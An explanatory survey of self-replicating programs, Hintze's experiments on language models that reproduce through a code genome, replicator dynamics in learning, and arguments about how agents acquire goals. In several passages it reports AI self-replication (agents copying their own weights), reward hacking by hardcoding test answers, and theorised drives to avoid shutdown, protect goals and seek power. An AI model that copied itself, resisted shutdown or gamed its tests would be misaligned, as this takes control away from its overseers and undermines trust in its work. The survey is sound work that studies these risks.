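Ray started with a program that could already copy itself, and so did Lenski's team. The experiments in *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started with random code. The main one used 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each, in a minimal language called BFF. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, and most of the others do nothing. In each round, the software pairs programs at random, joins each pair end to end, runs the result and separates the two halves. As they run, the programs can overwrite themselves and each other. There is no fitness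 function, so no score determines which programs the software keeps. However, if a program happens to copy itself over its partner, there are then two copies of it.

Self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs. They took over within the first 128 rounds in only 3 of 1,000 runs, so they were rarely present at the start. They took over about as often without random mutation. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copying programs arise mostly because programs modify themselves and each other.

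The results depended heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth that allows a one-byte self-copier, self-copiers took over within 1,000 rounds in nearly every run. In SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, the researchers saw no takeover even after billions of executions. The shortest self-copier they could write in it was 60 bytes. They then designed a variant in which 25 bytes were enough, but still no self-copier arose by itself. When they added a hand-written one, it often took over.

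Two years later, members of the same Google team revised their explanation in *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026). They used a detector that can identify a single self-copier before it spreads. The first self-copier appeared after an average of about 5 million programs when programs interacted, compared with 29 million when the researchers drew entirely new programs at random. But when they adjusted the odds so that half of the bytes were instructions or one other useful value, random drawing took only 94,000 programs.

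That comparison somewhat favors random search, because the researchers adjusted the odds using what they already knew about what a self-copier needs. When they instead mutated 1% of bytes at a time without adjusting the odds, it took 440 million programs to find one. Still, interaction is not an especially good way to find self-copiers, but they cannot spread without it, because a program that never affects another cannot replace it.

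### Five ways for a language model to reproduce

A language model can't copy itself the way a Tierra program does, because it normally has no access to its own weights. In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), Arend Hintze, who studies artificial life at Dalarna University in Sweden, compares five ways a model might reproduce.

| Mode | What offspring inherit | Source of variation | Cost of one copy | Result |
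|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the weight file | The exact weights | None | A file copy | Replicates but cannot evolve |
| Write a genome and train a new model on it | A string of code | Errors in writing the string | Training a small model | Evolves |
| Copy and mutate the weights | The weights | Random changes to the weights | A file copy | Dies out, stops mutating or improves slightly and stalls |
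| Teach a new model | The genome and part of the parent's knowledge | Errors in writing the string | Days on a powerful graphics card | Passes on the genome well and the knowledge poorly |
| Copy the weights and train the copy further | The weights and a training text | Changes to the text | One short training run | Hintze did not test it |

Copying the weight file is easy, and every copy is as capable as the original. But if all copies are identical, selection cannot favor one over another, because the covariance between any trait and fitness in the Price equation is zero. Different models that copied themselves could still compete, and the better copier would become more common, but no new traits would appear in any line.

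Safety tests of frontier models, the most capable of their time, cover this kind of copying. Hintze cites a 2024 experiment by Pan and colleagues in which agents copied their own weight files. In RepliBench, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in 2025, models managed many of the separate steps needed to set up copies elsewhere, but the testers concluded that the models were not yet a credible threat. Those models were much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) keeps self-replication among the five risks in its updated assessment of newer models.

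### A language model with a genome

Hintze's second mode uses an idea from the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how a machine could reproduce from a description of itself. The machine follows the description to build its offspring, then copies the description into the offspring. In Hintze's version, the description is a string of computer code, which he calls the genome.

Hintze describes a small language model that writes out its genome, a string of code, when given the prompt "Let there be life!" Surrounding software, which Hintze calls the box, runs the string as a program. The program creates a new language model and trains it on the same string until the new model can write it out. The box then gives the offspring the same prompt, and the cycle repeats. The box supplies the computing power but never inspects a genome or determines what an offspring will be. In the Darwin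 Gödel Machine, by contrast, an outer program manages the copying of agents.

Variation arises because a language model produces text by assigning a probability to each possible next character and picking one at random according to those probabilities. Even a model that has memorised its genome well occasionally picks a wrong character, and the error becomes a mutation.

The first ancestor had a genome of 1,791 bytes and about 1.2 million weights. Claude Opus 5.5, a commercial language model, wrote the genome for Hintze. He followed one line of descent for three generations and sampled 20 offspring from each parent. In successive generations, 14, 15 and 14 of the 20 were exact copies. None of the others could reproduce, because nearly any change to such compact code breaks it. One mutant, for instance, saved the new model under a misspelt file name, so the box could not find it.

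Hintze added 1,027 bytes of comments to test whether offspring inherit non-lethal mutations. The model copies these comments, but the computer ignores them. In one mutant, "evs." replaced the word "ever" in a comment. All 20 of its offspring carried the same error, and so did all 20 offspring of one of those.

Some other language models could write such genomes. Five of nine flagship models produced one whose offspring also reproduced, as did two of seven mid-sized models with publicly available weights. None of the 18 models that Hintze ran on local computers succeeded.

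### What selection improved and what decayed

The first ancestor already copied itself too well to leave much room for improvement. For the next experiment, Hintze used a deliberately poor replicator whose offspring were exact copies only about 5.5% of the time. A population of 100 competed for computing power. Each model received a budget *B*, spent *C* of it on its own training and paid *R* for each offspring, so the number of offspring was

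k = (B − C) / R, rounded down

With *B* at 40, *C* at 15.6 and *R* at 1 (in trillions of arithmetic operations), the ancestor had 24 offspring. The box picked 100 of all the offspring at random to form the next generation. A model could therefore leave more descendants by training with fewer operations or by copying itself more accurately.

Over 16 generations, the share of exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92%. The population nearly died out in generations 1 to 3, when only 7 to 12 of the 100 models could reproduce. Two mutations accounted for the improvement. Each deleted a line break, which disabled two lines of the genome. The first made the network slightly larger and the second made it learn faster. All 88 models that could reproduce in the last generation carried both. This was a single population, so other runs might improve more slowly or die out.

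An earlier run had failed because Hintze chose parents by how little training they needed, without counting whether their offspring could reproduce. In generation 17, a mutant that barely trained took 99 of the 100 parent places. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population was extinct one generation later.

Selection maintained only what affected survival under the rules of each experiment. In one lineage, Hintze selected for how well a controller caught small falling blocks and avoided large ones. The controller went from roughly chance performance to a perfect score in 107 steps. Another lineage carried 100 facts that its model could recite on request, but Hintze did not select for them. After 300 steps, 26 of the lines containing these facts had mutated, and the model answered 84 of the 100 questions correctly. Anything else a self-copying lineage carries, including useful or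 safe behaviour, could degrade in the same way if it doesn't affect copying.

### Why copying can become exact

In Hintze's third mode, a model outputs a program that copies the model's weights and changes a few of them at random. This avoids training, but the changes damage the copying program as easily as they alter anything else. Hintze started 100 populations at each of four mutation rates and selected for performance on the same block-catching task. Models that could still reproduce improved from 50% to an average of only 57 to 60%. Most populations died out at the highest mutation rate.

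Another 12 populations at that rate survived because they stopped mutating. For 20 generations, no offspring differed from its parent in any weight. In each population, a # sign had independently appeared in the line of code that changes the weights. The programming language Python ignores the rest of a line after a # sign.

If 6 of every 20 offspring die of copying errors, as with the first ancestor, a variant that makes no errors leaves 20 living offspring to its rivals' 14, or 43% more per generation. The disadvantage comes later, when its lineage has no new variants. Selection also tends to lower mutation rates in living organisms, but the rates never reach zero, because accurate copying takes time and energy and the last small improvements are too slight for selection to act on. Neither limit applies to copying a file, which can be done without errors.

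Hintze tried to prevent exact copying by giving a fitness of zero to any offspring identical to its parent. All 80 populations in that experiment died out. Exact copying limits a lineage's evolution, but the lineage can still spread.

### The cost of teaching

The models in these experiments held little information beyond their own genomes. A large language model can't put everything it has learned into a string of code, so it would have to generate text to train its offspring on. Hintze tried this with Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest commercially developed models, which has 0.6 billion weights. Its makers had trained it on about 36 trillion tokens (words and word fragments). Repeating that training for every offspring would cost far more than a hobbyist or a research group like Hintze's could afford.

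He trained a new model on up to 2 billion tokens from its parent. Training took about two days on a professional graphics card rented for $100 to $200, or three days on a consumer card. From about 1 billion tokens on, most of the offspring's own copies of the genome worked. But its knowledge was much worse than its parent's, and at 2 billion tokens it beat guessing on standard tests by only about a third as much.

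More text would help, but training would soon become slow. Hintze estimates that an offspring trained on 10 billion tokens would have about two-thirds of its parent's knowledge and take 10 to 16 days to make. A population of 100 would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card. He also expects each generation to lose more knowledge, because models trained on the output of other models gradually lose whatever is rare in it. The smallest model that wrote a working genome is 45 times larger than the one he trained. Cheaper hardware and better training methods could ease these limits.

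### Which systems met Lewontin's conditions

Natural selection requires variation, heredity and differences in fitness.

| System | Variation | Heredity | Differences in fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Avida | Yes | Yes | Yes, partly through rewards that the researchers chose |
| Random code in BFF | Yes | Once a self-copier appears | Once a self-copier appears |
| Random code in SUBLEQ | Yes | No | No |
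| Language model, exact copying of weights | No | Yes | None between identical copies |
| Language model, genome | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Language model, mutated weights | Yes, until mutation stops | Yes | Yes, until all are identical |
| Language model, teaching | Yes | Yes for the genome, partly for knowledge | Hintze made too few offspring to tell |

Exact copying is the practical way for large models to reproduce, but it doesn't produce the variation that evolution requires. Hintze's fifth mode, which is untested, could add it. An agent would copy its weights, then train the copy further on a text that the agent had inherited and altered, so its offspring would be capable but different from it. Researchers have already built parts of such a system, including language models that write their own training data, but Hintze knows of no system in which the training text itself is inherited, mutated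 and selected.

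## Is learning a kind of selection? The mathematics since 1973

The programs in Tierra competed for space. The actions of a single learner also compete, and under one simple learning rule their probabilities change, on average, according to the replicator equation. Several modern training methods also follow that equation or a distorted version of it.

### Cross's rule

In 1973 the economist John Cross proposed a rule for learning from rewards without knowing what the other options would have paid. The learner has a probability *x* for each action. It picks an action at random according to these probabilities and receives a payoff *u* between 0 and 1. It then changes the probabilities as follows:

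- The action it took goes from *x* to *x* + α*u*(1 − *x*).
- Every other action goes from *x* to *x* − α*ux*.

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the step. A payoff of 1 with α = 1 makes the learner certain to repeat the action, and a payoff of 0 changes nothing.

To find the average change for action *i*, weight each case by how often it happens. With probability x_i the learner takes action *i*, which then gains αu_i(1 − x_i). With probability x_j it takes some other action *j*, and action *i* loses αu_j x_i. In total,

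E[Δx_i] = x_i · αu_i(1 − x_i) − Σ_{j≠i} x_j · αu_j x_i = αx_i(u_i − ū)

where ū = Σ x_j u_j is the learner's average payoff over all its actions. An action therefore becomes more likely if it pays better than average, in proportion to how likely it already is. This is the replicator equation.

Conversely, a population whose members imitate successful neighbours behaves like a single learner using Cross's rule, according to *From Pheromones to Policies* (2025).

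### Two learners in the prisoner's dilemma

Dividing the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma by 5 puts them between 0 and 1. Suppose two learners use a learning rate of 1 and each cooperate half the time, so the four outcomes are equally likely.

| This learner | The other learner | Payoff | New probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 0.6 | 80% |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 50% |
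| Defects | Cooperates | 1 | 0% |
| Defects | Defects | 0.2 | 40% |

The average of the last column is 42.5%, so each learner moves 7.5 percentage points towards defection on average. The equation gives the same answer. The average payoff is 0.3 for cooperating, 0.6 for defecting and 0.45 overall, so the expected change is 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.45) = −0.075.

Slower learning does not change the direction, because α multiplies every term in the expected change. With α = 0.01, the average move in one round is a hundredth as large, and after 100 rounds the learners have again moved about 7 points towards defection. Slower learning does reduce the influence of luck. The standard deviation of a learner's probability of cooperating is 29 points after one full step, but only about 3 points after 100 small steps.

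Luck can decide the outcome when steps are large. A learner that exploits a cooperator in the first round described above will never cooperate again, because a probability that reaches 0 or 1 under this rule stays there, as *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020) points out. Other pairs happen to cooperate at the start, and each success makes them more likely to cooperate again. About 12% of pairs cooperate in every round forever, although the equation predicts a move towards defection.

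The economists Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin proved in 1997 that such accidents disappear as learning slows. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) states their theorem: as α approaches zero, with time measured in units of 1/α rounds, the learners' path approaches the solution of the replicator equation over any fixed period. The learners don't need to know that they are playing a game, a point that *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* makes about a related model in which each agent sees only its own rewards. Agents that anticipate each other's learning need a different analysis.

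### When learning favours cooperation

The equation applies to whatever the learner chooses between. Suppose that before each ten-round match, the two learners choose between always defecting and playing tit for tat. Dividing the match totals by 50 keeps them between 0 and 1. Against a partner who picks each strategy half the time, tit for tat earns 0.39 on average and constant defection earns 0.24, so a full step moves the learner 3.75 points towards tit for tat. The learner moves towards tit for tat whenever the partner chooses it more than one time in 17.

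Learners can also miss a better outcome even though no player would gain by leaving it alone. In Garrido-Merchán's version of the stag hunt, two players who hunt a stag together get 4 each, a player who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and a player who hunts stag alone gets 1. Hunting stag pays better only if the partner does so more than two-thirds of the time, so learners who start by choosing each option equally often move towards hare. When he models players who revise their choices one at a time and rarely make mistakes, both hunt hare 99.995% of the time. More training would not help them, because hunting hare is the safer choice when a partner might err.

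### Exploration as mutation

Cross's learner eventually stops trying actions that do badly. Many reinforcement learning systems instead keep exploring. In Q-learning, an agent estimates the value of each action and usually prefers those with higher estimates, but it sometimes takes others. A setting called the temperature, τ, controls how often. For a version that updates all the estimates at the same rate, the small-step limit is

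dx_i/dt = (x_i/τ)(u_i − ū) − x_i(log x_i − Σ x_j log x_j)

The first term is the replicator equation, sped up or slowed down by the temperature. The second pushes the probabilities towards equality, much as mutation keeps reintroducing types that selection removes. In the prisoner's dilemma above, each learner cooperates about 10% of the time at a temperature of 0.1. The equation is an approximation for ordinary Q-learning, which updates only the action taken.

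Most of these results cover games in which the situation doesn't change. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) notes that agents have a harder problem when their actions also change their surroundings, because they must weigh immediate rewards against later ones.

### Which modern methods match the equation

A modern policy usually gives each action a score and makes the action's probability proportional to e raised to that score. In the multiplicative weights method, the learner adds a small multiple of each action's payoff to its score. Adding 0.1 to a score multiplies the action's probability by about 1.105 before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. With small steps, this update again becomes the replicator equation. Natural policy gradient also gives this equation when the learner faces only one situation, because it measures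 step size by the change in the probabilities rather than in the scores.

Ordinary policy gradient, the basis of many widely used training methods, departs from it. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, show that it changes each score by

ηx_i(u_i − ū)

where η is the step size. The additional factor x_i slows down changes to rare actions. With two actions, the learner still moves in the direction of the replicator equation, but its speed is multiplied by 2x(1 − x). This halves the speed when the actions are equally likely and cuts it to a fiftieth when one of them has a probability of 1%.

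With three actions, even the direction can differ. The last two columns below show how fast each probability initially changes, in percentage points per unit of step size.

| Payoff | Current probability | Replicator equation | Ordinary policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 90% | +2.3 | +0.30 |
| 0.9 | 5% | +1.1 | −0.04 |
| 0 | 5% | −3.4 | −0.26 |

Under ordinary policy gradient, the best action becomes rarer at first because the most common action gains so much more. If the payoffs stay fixed, the best action still wins in the end.

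In a game, an action's payoff can change when the opponent changes strategy. Hennes and colleagues tested a player who gains by matching an opponent's choice of heads or tails, and who also has a third option that always loses. The opponent chose heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails from then on. With ordinary policy gradient, the player had made tails so unlikely by then that it was slow to switch, and its shortfall against always choosing tails grew in proportion to the length of the game. With multiplicative weights, the shortfall stayed constant. Their own method changes one line of the policy gradient algorithm to remove the factor that scales each action's update by its current probability.

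### Selection inside a language model

In a neural network, the same weights influence many behaviours, so rewarding one behaviour can make another more common. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built an example of this into a small language model. They trained it to answer multiple-choice questions in one of two ways. As "Alice", it answered correctly if the question was labelled A and refused if it was labelled B. As "Bob", it did the reverse. The questions were the same, and after training the model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half.

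The researchers then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A, and the model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions, to which the reward never applied. The habit of refusing B questions spread because it came with Alice's correct answers to A questions, much as a harmless or even harmful gene can spread because it sits next to a useful one on a chromosome. The same pattern appeared in three other models, the largest with 27 billion weights. But the two personas were artificial, and ordinary training may not produce such distinct competitors.

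Barzdukas and colleagues also proved that when two options earn exactly the same reward under ordinary policy gradient, the one that starts out more common gains on the other for as long as worse options remain. Under the replicator equation, the ratio between them would stay constant. A habit that a language model picked up from human text could therefore crowd out an equally rewarded alternative because it was more common at the start.

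### Mutation compared with gradient descent

Most neural networks learn by gradient descent. Training software calculates how the network's error depends on each weight, then moves all the weights a small distance in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Neuroevolution instead uses random mutations and selection. In the simplest version, the software adds a small random number to each weight and keeps the changes only if the error does not increase.

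Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved that for very small mutations, neuroevolution is gradient descent plus random noise. About half of all small mutations increase the error, and the software discards them. The others point in many directions, but their sideways movements cancel out on average, leaving a movement straight downhill of σ/√(2π) per step, or about 0.4σ, where σ is the typical change to one weight. A single network that mutates and sometimes reverts is enough to produce this result.

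In the researchers' tests, a network with 90 weights learned to reproduce a sine wave. Individual runs varied, but the average of 1,000 runs closely followed gradient descent. The average of 100 runs did the same for a network with 7,489 weights. With larger mutations, training no longer matched gradient descent, but the networks could still learn until the mutations became too large.

The two methods share an average direction but differ greatly in efficiency. According to the same formulas, the random part of a single step in the larger network is about 150 times as long as the average downhill part. On a constant slope, the downhill movement would take about 23,500 steps to catch up with the random wandering. This number of steps grows in proportion to the number of weights. Gradient descent has no such noise.

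### The Price equation and learning algorithms

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives a formula that covers natural selection, gradient descent and most other learning algorithms:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Here θ is the traits of a population or the weights of a network. The force *f* is the slope of performance, or how much performance improves as θ changes. The metric *M* determines how far a given force moves θ. The bias *b* covers changes that don't come from the current slope, such as momentum from earlier steps, and ξ is random noise.

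In natural selection, *M* is the variation in the population. In the earlier example, half of the AI systems carried a trait that promotes its own copying, so the trait's variance was 0.25. Carriers had a relative fitness 0.18 higher than the others. Multiplying the two gives the same increase of 0.045 as the Price equation. In simple gradient descent, *M* is a constant.

Frank stresses that his formula is a way of dividing up change, not an empirical hypothesis, so it cannot show that a learner will behave like a population. It does identify one important difference between them. Selection stops when *M* is zero, as it is among Hintze's exact copies, but a single network can keep improving by gradient descent without any variation.

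### Where the analogy stops

Within a learner, the competition is between behaviours rather than agents. When both learners in the prisoner's dilemma turn to defection, neither has replaced the other or left more copies. Results about generosity between relatives therefore don't automatically apply to learners. The two learners began as identical copies, with a relatedness of 1, so by Hamilton's rule they should help each other whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. They moved towards defection anyway, because each updated its policy only on its own payoff. Hamilton's reasoning would apply if someone kept or deleted identical agents in pairs, based on their combined payoff.

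Mutations also arise whether or not they would be useful, whereas gradient descent calculates a useful direction before it changes anything. Harris draws a similar contrast between DNA mutations, which are random and roughly reversible, and the directed changes that AI systems would make in designing their successors. Reinforcement learning is between the two. The agent chooses its actions partly at random and cannot learn from the reward of an action it never tries, but the algorithm then adjusts the weights in a calculated direction.

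The biggest difference is what counts as fitness. In a learner, it is a reward that the designer chose, which need not be related to the agent's survival. The shared reward described earlier is the sum of both payoffs, divided by 6 to keep it between 0 and 1. Under the same learning rule, a full step with this reward moves each learner 8.3 points towards cooperation instead of 7.5 points towards defection. The equation predicts which behaviours become common under a given reward, but not what motives, if any, the trained system has.

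### Darwinian, Lamarckian and agent-directed adaptation

Learning and selection among agents can also work together. An AI developer can start a new model from the weights of a trained one, so the new model inherits what the old one learned. The biologist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck thought that animals pass on what they acquire during their lives in a similar way, though they mostly don't. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares how quickly a population adapts with and without such inheritance.

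Individuals in their model choose between two actions. In each generation, one action succeeds for everyone and the other leaves no offspring. If the first action succeeds with probability *p*, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when a share *p* of its members choose it, since a lineage that always chose the same action would eventually die out. Lo and Zhao measure maladaptation by growth regret, the expected growth that a lineage loses each generation by choosing the first action with some other probability *f*:

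R = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

In their main example, *p* changes from 0.4 to 0.6. Lineages that keep the old behaviour then have a regret of 0.081, which means they grow about 8% less per generation than lineages with the new one. Only 1 in 10,000 individuals starts with the new behaviour. Lo and Zhao compare three ways for the population to adapt:

- **Darwinian:** behaviours are fixed, and the better-adapted lineage slowly becomes more common.
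- **Lamarckian:** the other lineage also learns, closing 10% of its remaining gap to the best behaviour in each generation, and passes on the improvement.
- **Agent-directed:** before learning, that lineage also generates one or more variants of its behaviour, each closing a random share of the gap of up to 50%. An evaluator keeps the best.

The table gives the average number of generations until regret falls to a given share of its initial value, over 200,000 simulations.

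| Remaining regret | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, one variant | Agent-directed, ten variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

Most of the Darwinian delay comes from waiting for a very rare lineage to become common. Reducing regret from 1% to 0.1% of its initial value takes 15 generations with selection alone and 11 with inherited learning. Learning is faster in the long run only if it closes more than about 7.8% of the gap per generation, and Lo and Zhao assumed 10%.

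Other assumptions also favour the faster methods. The model has no mutation, so Darwinian adaptation is impossible unless an individual already has the right behaviour. Every variant moves in the right direction, whereas most of the changes in Hintze's self-copying models were fatal. The comparison also counts generations rather than computation. When each variant adds to the computation required, Lo and Zhao find that the search requiring the least uses a limited number of variants.

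The agents do not need information about the best behaviour, but their evaluator does. If the evaluator's target is wrong, the agents approach it just as quickly, and generating more variants speeds them up. In the model, selection can still correct this, because the lineage that started with the right behaviour keeps it and has more offspring. The correction can take a very long time if the error is small. With a target of 0.55 instead of 0.6, the correct lineage grows only about 0.5% faster per generation. Starting from 1 in 10,000, it would need about 1,800 generations to make up half the population.

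## Where a trained agent's goals come from: arguments and evidence since 2008

Reward makes a behaviour more common, but the same behaviour can serve different goals. A chess program that protects its queen might do so because its designers gave it points for keeping pieces, because it is trying to win and a queen helps, or because protecting the queen usually went along with winning in the games it trained on. In most positions, all three kinds of program would play the same move. But when winning requires giving up the queen, only the program that is trying to win can be relied on to do it.

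An agent could come to protect itself in the same three ways. Its designers could reward it for staying in operation, it could need to stay in operation to finish some other task, or training could favour self-protection as a by-product. A "goal" here is a result that a system's behaviour tends to bring about even when circumstances change. Having such a goal does not require feelings, though some critics think it is wrong to attribute even this kind of goal to present AI systems.

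### Goals trained in by reward

Designers can rarely reward exactly what they care about, so they reward something measurable that usually goes with it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent that was rewarded for seeing fewer dry tomato plants and learned to put a bucket over its head.

People reward the means to a goal as well as the goal itself. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, identify this mistake as a source of misalignment, a mismatch between an AI system's goals and those its designers intended. Suppose a delivery robot gets 1 point for each parcel. Because it can't deliver anything with an empty battery, its designers add 0.1 points for each minute on the charger. If a delivery takes 20 minutes, delivering earns 0.05 points a minute and charging earns 0.1. The robot earns the most by staying on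 the charger, so the designers have rewarded it for looking after itself instead of working.

Alexander Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that an agent can pursue the things that earned it reward in training without pursuing reward itself. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. For example, an agent trained to get pizza would be a reward optimizer if it reliably preferred reward without pizza to pizza without reward.

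Turner expects ordinary training to produce few such agents. In the policy-gradient methods he discusses, the algorithm uses reward to adjust the network, but the network may never represent that reward. If the network has never tampered with its reward during training, the algorithm has also never reinforced tampering.

In a note added in 2023, Turner limits the essay to methods that adjust a policy directly from the rewards received, without a model of the actions' consequences. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* records an objection from the writer Gwern Branwen, who thinks reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner's argument is clearly weaker for an agent that plans by comparing the predicted rewards of different actions, since its choices depend on those predictions.

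Language models often cheat on their training tasks, for example by writing the expected test answers directly into a program. This is known as reward hacking. In a later post, Turner, writing as TurnTrout, replied that such a model has found an unintended solution, which is different from pursuing the reward signal for its own sake.

### Goals that serve other goals

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would develop certain "drives". He meant tendencies that appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture, was a robot that only wants to play chess:

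- If someone switches the robot off, it plays no more chess, so it has a reason to prevent this.
- If someone changes its goal, it will play less chess in future, so it has a reason to protect the goal.
- If it improves its own software, it will play better in every later game.
- If it has more energy, materials and computing power, it can play more or better chess, and nothing in its goal counts against taking them from others.

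The same reasoning applies to almost any other goal. An agent pursues instrumental goals because they serve its other goals, and certain instrumental goals are useful for a wide range of final goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this the instrumental convergence thesis.

The argument assumes a system that chooses whatever best serves a goal, and Omohundro thought self-improvement would lead to such systems. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, wasting resources. Biological and economic competition creates pressure against such inconsistencies only when a competitor exploits them, but a system that can examine its own design could remove them in advance.

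But consistency doesn't determine what the system prefers. A robot that always prefers obeying a command to shut down to playing another game is consistent and has no reason to resist shutdown.

Thorstad distinguishes the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue power. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people. The argument for human extinction or permanent subjugation further requires that many AI systems pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity.

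### The power-seeking theorem

In Omohundro's argument, "almost any goal" is an informal phrase. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave it a mathematical meaning. They worked with Markov decision processes, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves between states and each state has a reward. The power of a state *s* is

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

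where V*(s) is the most discounted reward that the agent can collect starting from *s*, R(s) is the reward for being in *s* now, and E is the average over possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can no longer influence it. The factor in front keeps power from growing without limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1.

Suppose the reward of each state is a random number between 0 and 1. Shutdown, which the agent can never leave, has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. A state from which the agent can choose between two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers. With *n* states to choose from, each at most one step away, the power is *n*/(*n* + 1).

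The theorem is about what happens when the same rewards are attached to different states. In a simplified version of the researchers' example, an agent goes left, goes right or shuts down, and then stays where it is forever. The left has one place to stay and the right has two. Four different rewards can be assigned to these three places and the off state in 24 ways.

| Choice | Places to stay | Assignments that make it the best choice |
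|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | 12 of 24 |
| Left | 1 | 6 of 24 |
| Shut down | 1 | 6 of 24 |

The proof pairs each reward assignment that favours left with one that favours right. If going left is best, swapping the reward on the left with one of those on the right makes going right best, so left can never be favoured by a majority of assignments. The argument depends only on the agent having at least as many similar options on the right as on the left, not on the size of the rewards.

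Turner and colleagues proved that avoiding shutdown gives the highest average reward for at least half of the assignments in their example. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised this share to at least three-quarters, as in the table. The paper also suggests that in the video game Pac-Man, dying immediately might be the best choice for as few as one in a million reward functions, because a living player can reach so many other states.

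The result for shutdown depends on several assumptions. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent knows which one it is in. The agent follows an optimal policy, and later rewards count as much as immediate ones. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can't leave, while other actions lead to more places where it can stay. Each way of assigning the rewards to states counts equally in determining what holds for "most" of them.

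### From optimal policies to trained networks

Turner and colleagues expected their conclusions to apply more widely, but noted that learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments and that most real tasks hide some relevant information from the agent. Designers also don't assign rewards at random. If they give the off state the highest reward in the example above, the optimal agent shuts down. The other 18 assignments don't affect what it does because, as Thorstad puts it, an agent maximizes its own values and not rearrangements of them.

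A second gap is that training doesn't specify a reward for every situation. If an agent could never disable its off switch during training, many reward functions fit its experience equally well, including some that make disabling the switch optimal and some that don't. Which of them, if any, describes the trained network's behaviour depends on how the network generalises.

Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal to learned policies. It replaces optimality with a weaker condition, roughly that changing an agent's parameters can redirect it towards different outcomes. This condition applies to many more systems, but the theory still relies on counting possible parameter settings. Predicting what a real agent will do also requires knowing which settings training makes likely.

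Thorstad also objects that the number of states depends on how one models the environment. He replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it might count a different sheep in each state. If Dreamland had 97 places to stay and there were three elsewhere, entering it would be best for about 97% of the assignments. One could then make most agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. If a sensible agent would treat all the sheep as equivalent to being switched off, we can learn little about shutdown by counting states.

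The theorem shows that avoiding shutdown can be optimal without an evolved survival instinct, which was the point in dispute. It is less clear how much the theorem predicts. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) concludes that there is some truth to instrumental convergence, but that we often can't tell which options would give an agent more power unless we know its final goals. He finds instrumental convergence more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

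### Goals as by-products of training

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Evan Hubinger and colleagues, 2019) describes another way unintended goals could arise. Gradient descent might produce a "mesa-optimizer", a network that itself searches for actions that achieve some objective. That objective could differ from the one the network was trained on. Training would still favour the network as long as its own objective led to good performance on the training data, and the difference between the two objectives might not appear until the situation changed.

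Their main illustration was human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but people don't generally try to have as many descendants as possible. They want food, sex, comfort and status, which used to lead to descendants more reliably than they do now, and many use contraception. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) describes how such desires arise. An animal that spits out bitter berries avoids many poisons. Heylighen calls taste a vicarious selector, a term from the psychologist Donald Campbell, because it rejects a harmful action before natural selection can eliminate the animal. Like any substitute, it sometimes fails, for instance when a poisonous fruit tastes sweet.

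Thorstad recounts an early case in machine learning, a 2022 experiment by Langosco and colleagues. An agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which required a key, so collecting keys was useful throughout training. When the agent later played in an environment with plenty of keys, it kept collecting them at the expense of opening chests. Another agent, which had learned to harvest trees where there were many, kept cutting them down as fast as possible in new environments and destroyed the forest.

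These were small networks trained on little besides their game. Thorstad doubts that we can learn much from them about language models. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, could explain to him why collecting keys and ignoring chests would be a mistake. He adds that no known example of a wrongly learned goal comes close to a desire to disempower humanity.

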